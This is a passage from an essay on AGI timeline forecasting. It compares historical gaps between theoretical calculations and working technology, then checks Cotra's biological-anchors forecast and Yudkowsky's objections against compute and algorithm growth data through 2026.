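λ is the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre, and σ is the fission cross-section, the size of the target that each nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had measured σ for fast neutrons, so they assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres. That gave a distance of 2.6 centimetres, a radius of 2.1 centimetres and a mass of 600 grams. They suggested about a kilogram for a bomb.

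In *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Reed (2025) gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms and attributes the low estimate to the assumed cross-section. Because a sphere's mass grows with the cube of its radius, a radius about four times too small made the mass nearly 80 times too small. Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), nevertheless calls the analysis fundamentally sound, and *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the guess was reasonable at the time.

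Most of the work remained after the calculation. Nobody had yet isolated a gram of uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls proposed to separate it in heated tubes, and estimated that 100,000 tubes would produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, a kilogram would take ten days and 46 kilograms would take 15 months. The first test came on 16 July 1945, a little over five years after the memorandum. The device used plutonium, an element that chemists had not discovered when Frisch and Peierls wrote. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used uranium and brought separate pieces together, as Frisch and Peierls had proposed.

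Satellites took much longer. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

Staying in a low orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometres a second. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, the rocket must weigh at least 14 times as much full as empty, and more than 20 times allowing for gravity and air resistance. Tsiolkovsky also proposed suitable fuels, liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. But nobody flew a liquid-fuelled rocket until 1926, when Robert Goddard's stayed up for about two and a half seconds. Engineers still needed powerful pumps, engines that didn't melt, guidance, and stages that fall away when empty. They also needed governments willing to pay for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, 54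 years after Tsiolkovsky published his equation.

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British nuclear laboratory at Harwell, worked out what a fusion reactor would have to achieve. Fusion joins light nuclei, which release energy when they merge but repel each other until they do, so the fuel must be extremely hot. Lawson's condition for the easiest fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, is roughly

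n × τ ≥ 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre

at 100 million degrees or more. Here n is the number of nuclei in a cubic metre, and τ is how long the fuel keeps its heat. A thin gas with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre has to stay hot for about a second. Fuel a hundred billion times denser needs only ten trillionths of a second.

Lawson's condition applies to any design, but he had no design that could meet it. The first approach to meet it uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel, and nobody built a working laser until 1960. In August 2021, a shot at the National Ignition Facility in California met versions of the condition, by the researchers' own analysis, but released less energy than the laser delivered. In December 2022, 67 years after Lawson's calculation, another shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy after the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target. The laser drew about 300 megajoules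 from the grid for that shot, so a power station was still a long way off.

| Technology | Calculation | Still missing | First success | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Critical mass, 1940 | Pure uranium-235, measured cross-sections, a way to assemble the bomb | Test, 1945 | 5 years |
| Satellite | Speed a rocket can gain, 1903 | Liquid-fuel engines, staging, guidance, money | Sputnik, 1957 | 54 years |
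| Laboratory fusion | Density, heat and time, 1955 | Any device able to hold or crush the fuel | Ignition, 2022 | 67 years |

The atomic bomb comes closest to supporting Shimi. Frisch and Peierls had a figure and an outline of a method, and a government at war could afford to build the bomb, although it cost far more than they expected. Tsiolkovsky had an outline that nobody could yet build, and Lawson had only the condition. Tsiolkovsky's and Lawson's figures were correct enough to use, but the technologies were still more than half a century away.

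### How distant flight and the bomb looked

Yudkowsky gives more detail on his flight and bomb examples in an earlier essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He writes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later.

The remark comes from Wright's own confession, which Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* reproduces and Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* dates to 1908. According to Time, he predicted a thousand years instead. Whichever he said, he had reason to be pessimistic, because the brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from existing tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes. They therefore learned what a wing had to be like only about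 two years before they flew.

The physicist Enrico Fermi was similarly doubtful about chain reactions. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Fermi called the idea a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, put it at 10%. That was in early 1939, before anyone had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that useful nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but admits he didn't keep the citation.

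These stories are weaker evidence than they look. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 more rolls. Likewise, someone who sees a steady 2% chance of success each year will say "fifty years" right up to the end, and may have judged the odds correctly. Wright and Fermi are also famous because their doubts turned out to be wrong so soon, while people who said fifty years and waited fifty get less attention.

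They do show that somebody can be close to success without knowing it. Yudkowsky adds that timing depends on the people who know most, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Frisch and Peierls, for example, urged the government to keep their memorandum on the bomb secret in case German scientists had not had the idea. A forecaster outside such a project could have read everything in print in 1944 and still thought the bomb was distant.

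The cases of Wright and Fermi raise a different problem from the one in the dilemma. Shimi says that whoever has a method is close, whereas Wright and Fermi were close before they knew they had one. Yudkowsky comes nearer to Shimi's claim in his essay, where he says that a forecaster could know AGI is decades away only by knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. He thinks people are unlikely to know this until they have all the pieces.

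### What physics supplied

Someone defending the dilemma can reply that the bomb, the satellite and fusion are unfair comparisons. Lawson could use known physics to work out what a fusion reactor had to achieve before anyone could design one, but there is no accepted theory of what an AGI has to compute. Researchers may therefore not learn how much compute AGI needs until they know how to build it.

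Peierls published a formula for the critical mass in 1939 but put no numbers into it, because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. By early 1940, the formula needed only a few quantities that experimenters could measure. When Frisch and Peierls got one of them wrong, other physicists could find the mistake and recalculate.

Knowledge lowers a physical requirement too, but here physicists can use theory to calculate by how much. In their formula, the critical radius falls as the density rises, and the critical mass is inversely proportional to the square of the density. A designer who learns to compress the metal to twice its normal density therefore needs a quarter as much of it. In the earlier notation, R = f(K), physicists could derive the f that people have to guess for AGI.

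Even in physics, a formula can give a definite requirement for a method that can't work. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that about 40 tonnes of ordinary uranium oxide would sustain a chain reaction. No amount would, because ordinary uranium on its own absorbs too many of the neutrons. Further measurements and a better account of how uranium absorbs neutrons soon exposed the error. Yudkowsky suspects that Cotra's requirement for a brain-sized network also describes something impossible. To find such an error, a forecaster of AGI would have to build the system and watch it stop improving.

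Fermi's reactor shows what such a theory adds to a measured trend. His team built it from layers of graphite and uranium, and measured the neutrons as the pile grew. They knew that the reaction would sustain itself when each fission led, on average, to one more, so they could extrapolate from their measurements. By the evening before the test, they knew that the 57th layer would be enough. AI researchers have a similar trend in scaling laws, but nobody has derived what level on it corresponds to AGI.

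An anecdote in Yudkowsky's 2017 essay suggests how little theory there was at the time. At a conference where a panel of leading AI researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. This is only one anecdote, told by someone with a side in the argument, and people can find it hard to answer such a question on the spot. But a physicist who knew Lawson's condition could have said immediately how far each fusion machine fell short.

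At least one mathematical theory of general intelligence includes a compute requirement. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent, AIXI, which considers every possible program that might explain what it observes. It would need infinite compute. A limited version needs roughly t × 2ˡ steps for each action, and performs at least as well as any program of up to l bits and t steps per action that comes with a proof of how well it does. If l were the size of the human genome, about six billion bits, the number of steps would have nearly two billion digits. This is another method that people can describe but will never be able to run. Nobody knows how long or how slow the simplest generally intelligent program is, so the formula replaces the question of how much compute AGI requires with an equally hard one about l and t.

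### The brain as an existence proof

People who use biological anchors could answer that they don't need a theory because they have a working example. Someone who captured an enemy's bomb could weigh it and learn that this much material is enough, without understanding how the bomb worked. Similarly, they can estimate a brain's computation without knowing how the brain thinks.

Estimates of how much computation the brain does vary widely. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2001 estimate as 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's. Yudkowsky's character Eliezer also allows that the true figure might include the slow chemical changes inside neurons that alter the strength of their connections. The imaginary Moravec expects these to matter much less than the far more frequent signals between cells. Humbali wonders whether AGI might require simulating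 every molecule that carries those signals, which Eliezer dismisses as far-fetched. Still, at Moravec's rate of growth, the 2,000-fold difference between the estimates moves the date by only about 11 years.

A bigger problem is that nobody can copy the brain's design. Someone who weighs a captured bomb learns how much material is enough for a person who can copy the bomb. Moravec therefore needs a further argument, and Yudkowsky gives him a plausible one, that engineers are close enough to biology in skill to need at most one or two orders of magnitude more compute. That may be true, but it is an estimate of human skill, and the brain provides no evidence for it.

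Earlier existence proofs had the same limitation. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but the Wrights still had to measure which wings would lift a man. The Sun showed that fusion could produce energy, but a reactor temperature estimated from the Sun would have been much too low. The Sun's centre is only about 15 million degrees, several times cooler than Lawson's condition requires. Fusion can continue there because gravity holds the fuel in place for billions of years, and even so a cubic metre of the core produces only a few hundred watts. Lawson instead used measured reaction rates, which he could use to calculate what would happen under conditions quite unlike the Sun's.

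The brain weakens the objector's reply. It gives us a rough estimate of the compute needed to run a general intelligence without our having to know how to build AGI, and it shows that the amount isn't impossibly large. But we can't infer from it how much compute people will need to develop AGI with what they know in a given year.

### What remains of the claim about nearness

Two parts of the dilemma's last step still hold. The first is nearly true by definition: a project with a method it can afford is close to AGI, apart from the years needed to make the method work. The second is that, without a theory that determines how much compute AGI needs, people will probably get a figure accurate enough to date AGI to within a few years only by measuring systems that are already close to it. Rough ranges can come decades earlier.

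The history of the atomic bomb fits this, even though physicists had a theory. Leo Szilard stated the condition for a chain reaction in 1933, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history page. An element had to release more than one neutron for each one it absorbed. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and nobody discovered that uranium could split until December 1938. Frisch and Peierls's 1940 estimate of the critical mass was nearly 80 times too low. Los Alamos didn't have enough enriched uranium for Frisch and his group to find the critical mass, by bringing pieces of it together, until 1945, when the bomb was months away.

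The claim could be false for AGI. Researchers might develop a theory that identifies the necessary level of performance, or show with smaller experiments that an inefficient method would work at a scale nobody can yet afford. Either would give them a good figure for the requirement well in advance, as Lawson had for fusion. Shimi's version of the claim rules this out, while the weaker version only makes it unlikely.

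The three delays of 5, 54 and 67 years are too few to establish a rate that could be applied to AGI, and they come from well-known cases that ended in success. The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice. In 1813 the British mathematician William Moore published much the same rocket equation as Tsiolkovsky, and counting from then makes the wait for a satellite 144 years. Other calculations haven't led to a working technology so far. For example, engineers have known since the 1960s roughly how strong a space elevator's cable would have to be to stretch from the ground into orbit, but nobody has built one.

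## What progress since 2020 has tested

Cotra circulated her draft in 2020, so it can now be compared with about six years of data. The data are a good test of her projections for spending, hardware and algorithms. Yudkowsky's objection was to her estimate of the compute AGI requires, and the data are a much weaker test of that, because nobody can measure how much compute AGI takes until somebody has built it.

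### Faster growth than forecast

In 2025 John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. He was checking a later model by Tom Davidson, but most of his corrections apply to Cotra's too. Alexander uses this work in Astral Codex Ten's review of her forecast and arrives at these yearly growth rates:

| Quantity | Forecast by Cotra and Davidson | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
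| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which includes better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but physical compute alone grew that fast. Over five years, 3.6-fold growth multiplies effective compute by about 600, and 10.7-fold growth multiplies it by about 140,000. The gap is wider in Crox's own comparison, which has a forecast of 2.5-fold and an observed rate of about 12-fold.

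Physical compute depends on how much a company spends on chips, how much computing a dollar buys, and how long the training run lasts. Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices. They left out the length of the run, though a company can get more FLOP from the same chips by training longer.

Cotra's compute forecast looks even better when judged only on the years that have passed. She expected a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, 4,000 times the size of the largest runs of 2020. That is about fivefold growth a year. She expected growth to slow to 1.9-fold a year afterwards, so the single rate in the table averages a fast period and a slow one. Alexander credits her with predicting the size of the largest model of 2025 almost exactly. Her spending forecast was also roughly right. She had assumed a $1 billion run in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5,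 released that February, cost about $400 million to train. One reader of Alexander's review, who had thought in 2020 that she was confusing venture capital with the debt markets that spending on this scale would need, now concedes that she was right.

Algorithms therefore account for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth, measured in orders of magnitude. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and finds a similar rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In both, the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, and the line is about the same for the two families even though their algorithms differ. The paper combines this relationship with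 a theoretical model of how horizons grow to reach its estimate. How to measure algorithmic progress is still disputed, but both estimates are far above Cotra's.

Correcting this one number would not have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations, as Alexander says it would, unless she had also removed her cap on the total gain from algorithms. Under that cap, the medium-horizon requirement cannot fall below 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the requirement reaches that floor in 2026 instead of about 2040, but enough physical compute to meet it still isn't available until 2043. Without the cap, the same calculation gives 2032.

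Some critics had noticed that this part of the forecast was weak. The blogger nostalgebraist mainly argued that Cotra's model repeated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He added in passing that readers had little reason to trust her algorithmic forecast, since she said she had spent the least time on it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra forecast, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for quantities such as the halving time of compute prices, instead of distributions that could change over time.

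Hobbhahn's criticism helps explain why Cotra gave early dates so little probability. She spread the compute requirement over more than twenty orders of magnitude but let the growth rates vary far less, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031. If it arrives in 2030, her forecast will have been poor but not absurd, since about one in ten events should happen by the date to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance.

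### Davidson's model and the 2030 rerun

Cotra's model doesn't include AI helping to produce better AI. Davidson added this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He treats research as economic production, in which people and computers improve chips and algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks, so progress speeds up. Investors in the model also start putting in money as fast as they can once AI can do about 6% of the economy's tasks, or 20% of those in AI research.

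Davidson estimates that AI that can do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his simulation, the median time to cross that gap is three years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the feedback from AI research moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043. But as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, Davidson set the compute requirement by the same method as Cotra. His central figure was 10³⁶ FLOP.

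Alexander writes that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030, which is about when people now expect AGI. This makes it sound as if the measured growth rates were enough to correct the date. But Crox made two separate changes, and only one of them was based on measured growth. He started from a date of about 2040 for AI that can do every task in the economy:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
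|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios with different assumptions about how automation and growth would proceed. Their dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, and the 2030 figure is their mean.

Crox needed the model's algorithms to improve threefold a year, the measured rate. Davidson assumes that each doubling of the resources put into algorithm research brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept that assumption and let the resources grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 raised to the power 1.25 is about 3. The model then reproduces the measured rate, but this match doesn't show that the model's explanation of the rate is correct.

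To estimate the requirement, Crox put the effective compute used by the best models of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ FLOP and guessed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from there to full automation takes another 5.3 orders of magnitude, so the requirement comes to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, less than a thousandth of Davidson's own figure. Crox admits that good evidence for the 2.5% is hard to find, but choosing 1% would have raised the requirement only to about 5 × 10³² FLOP.

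The remaining distance matters much more. Davidson estimates that going from 1% to full automation takes six orders of magnitude. In Crox's most cautious scenario the distance is eight, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson chose his figure by weighing seven considerations, including how AI improves with size in different fields and how animals' behaviour varies with brain size. Crox's requirement has a firmer starting point than Cotra's because it begins with models that people have built and used. But nobody had measured the remaining distance, and part of Davidson's case for his estimate is another comparison with brains.

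Crox's version is easier to check soon. In his central scenario, AI can do more than 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all by the end of 2028. If AI reached 20% on time and then stayed there for years, the mistake would probably be in his estimate of how far AI still had to go.

### What a matching date can confirm

The rerun's date agrees with what many forecasters now expect, but that is weak evidence for its estimate of how much compute AGI needs. The forecasters have been watching the same growth in compute that Crox put into the model, so their agreement isn't independent. Many other compute requirements would also give a date around 2030 if the growth rates were chosen to produce it.

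Older forecasts show that an accurate date is weak evidence for the method behind it. AI Futures Project recounts that around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. They used Moravec's method, which leaves out the compute needed for training. Moravec himself had already moved his forecast to 2040. If AGI arrives in 2028, Kurzweil's and Legg's dates will have been far more accurate than Cotra's, even though she corrected this serious omission.

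The data can still rule out some requirements from below. If developers have used a certain amount of effective compute and AGI hasn't appeared, that amount probably wasn't enough. Cotra used this argument in 2020 to exclude anything under 10²³ FLOP. Faster growth makes the argument more powerful, because developers work through her anchors sooner. The table starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes that growth stays constant:

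| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Reached at 3.6-fold growth a year | Reached at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

On these numbers, effective compute has already passed the median of the lifetime anchor. Anyone who thinks AGI doesn't exist yet should therefore give that anchor even less than the 5% weight Cotra gave it. The medium-horizon anchor, which she weighted most heavily, will be tested in the early 2030s. If growth continued and there were still no AGI by 2040, all six anchors would look too low.

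Two things could spoil this test. First, the faster rate counts every measured improvement in algorithms as progress from the methods of 2020, and some may not be. Second, growth could slow before effective compute reaches the higher anchors. Crox expects electricity to become a serious obstacle for training runs of about 10²⁹ physical FLOP, chip production and data at about 10³⁰, and delays in moving data between chips at about 10³¹. If the largest run of 2025 was the size Cotra predicted and the largest runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, they will reach the first of these limits in about 2029 and the last in about 2033.

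Money may run short at around the same time. Crox thinks the present pace can last only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train its next models, and about as much again to run them for customers. He doubts that investors would pay unless AGI looked very close. Companies could shift some of their existing spending to training. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which only $400 million went to training GPT-4.5. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a theoretical model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. If that is right, a slowdown would delay both AGI and the test of the anchors.

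### Whether the anchors cancelled out by luck

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest cancel out, he writes, so the average is close to the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Removing all the others barely changes the forecast. He isn't sure whether this happened because averaging many guesses works or by luck.

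Cotra's other anchors do roughly cancel out. The median of her combined distribution is about 10³⁵ FLOP and that of the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, a difference of about a year at the growth she forecast. But the median was bound to fall near that anchor because she put equal weight on either side of it. The lower anchors (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) have a combined weight of 35%. The higher ones (long-horizon and evolution), together with her allowance for every anchor being too low, also add up to 35%.

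Cotra chose those weights by judgement and said others might reasonably choose very different ones. Moving 20 points of weight from the higher anchors to the short-horizon one would give a median well below the medium-horizon figure. So the cancellation shows only that her distribution was balanced around the medium-horizon anchor. Whether that was a good place to balance it depends on how much compute AGI needs. Alexander's evidence on this is mostly that the anchors match how far AI has come and how far it feels like it has to go.

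He also uses METR's time horizons to judge the anchors. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and when he wrote, they could do a growing share of tasks that take hours, so he rules out the "seconds" anchor. He also thinks horizons of years are unlikely to be necessary, because people can divide most long projects into parts that take less than a year. For example, he suggests that the average employee may not stay at an AI company for more than a year, yet these companies finish long projects.

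METR and Cotra use "horizon" to mean different things. METR's horizon describes the tasks a finished model can do, and Cotra's describes how long a model in training has to wait for useful feedback. Predicting the next word gives that feedback immediately, and the models METR tests got much of their training this way. Their success on tasks that take a person hours is therefore some evidence for Cotra's short horizon. Developers now also train models on long tasks that they score only at the end, so the evidence is mixed. It doesn't rule out the short-horizon anchor, and developers probably haven't reached that anchor's median compute requirement yet.

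### Cotra's revision

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022 and probably expects AGI even sooner now. She made the change before ChatGPT came out, and said it came mostly from thinking more and talking to people, and less from events in the world.

A commenter on Alexander's review saw this as a warning sign. He suspected that social pressure had more or less decided the original date, without any intention to deceive. If Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, he suggested, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date reasonable. Alexander replied that looking into the forecast had made him believe this less. He thought she had made reasonable use of the little research on algorithms, and that almost everything else in the model had turned out to be right. Even if she had rounded her main source's rate up instead of down,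 he said, the date would still have been much too late.

The commenter answered that Cotra's revision had about five parts, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So there were other sensible ways to get an earlier date from the same model. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that a model with enough adjustable assumptions can produce whatever date seems reasonable. It doesn't show that social pressure influenced Cotra, and the commenter admitted that his suspicion was hard to disprove. Cotra moved her median by about twelve years with little new evidence from the world, and much of the later data on compute and algorithms supported an earlier date.

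### What became of Yudkowsky's predictions

Yudkowsky guessed that the GPT architecture would level off at about GPT-4 if someone enlarged it to the size of a brain and kept the training techniques of 2021. Nobody has tried this. It would take about 10³¹ FLOP by Cotra's short-horizon estimate.

Systems descended from GPT have gone far beyond GPT-4. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167. METR's 50% time horizon also rose, from three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

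These systems differ from the one Yudkowsky described. Since o1, developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and have let models do much more computing before they answer. The index rose by about eight points a year until the spring of 2024 and about 15 a year after that. It was already rising before the change, so the new training sped up progress rather than restarting it. This weakens a possible defence of Yudkowsky, that the original method was reaching its limits and a new one took over. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can check. Many tests consist of such tasks, so the index may overstate how much the models have improved at everything else.

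Yudkowsky's literal claim is therefore untested, but anyone who relied on it to predict the following five years would have been badly wrong. Karnofsky's weaker claim in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that something fairly close to GPT was a strong contender, has done better, because the leading systems have so far stayed fairly close to GPT. Nobody yet knows whether any of them will lead to AGI.

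Yudkowsky also predicted that a new paradigm would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander writes that no such shift has happened. He sees only two sudden changes in the history of AI so far. Training runs started growing faster in about 2010, and time horizons started growing faster in about 2024, when models began to do more computing before answering. Cotra already knew about the first change. Alexander doesn't think the second is the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind, which he compares to learning to build an aeroplane between 1900 and 1920.

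Yudkowsky's claim in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* was more conditional. He wrote that if AGI came in 2040, people would reach it by a route that Cotra didn't know how to take, but that if it came in 2025, some researchers might already know the route in 2021. Deep learning might still be the leading method when AGI arrived, but only if that happened before 2030. The absence of a new paradigm by 2026 is consistent with all of this. AGI built with today's methods in the mid-2030s would contradict it, and Alexander, whose median forecast is 2034, thinks something like this could well happen.

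The reasoning models of 2024 show how hard the prediction will be to judge. They still use the same kind of network as earlier models, and their developers improve them partly by adding compute. But they also rely on compute used while answering, which Cotra's formula leaves out. So Yudkowsky was partly right to warn that her quantities might not describe the first AGI, though Alexander may be right that the change was too small to explain much of the error in her date.

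Yudkowsky's claim that 2050 was too late has fared best. Most forecasters have moved toward earlier dates, as Cotra did within a year or so of his essay. Karnofsky inferred from the dialogue that Yudkowsky's median was between 2025 and 2040, a range that includes many current forecasts. Karnofsky's own median was around 2060. But so far the claim can only be judged against other forecasts, and those could change again. In 2025 many well-known forecasters moved their dates later.

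Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better long before 2050. Alexander thinks the first is happening. Yudkowsky had allowed for it, but his guess about GPT suggests that he expected the second. If AGI arrives soon from a descendant of GPT, Yudkowsky will have been right that Cotra's date was too late, but largely wrong about why.
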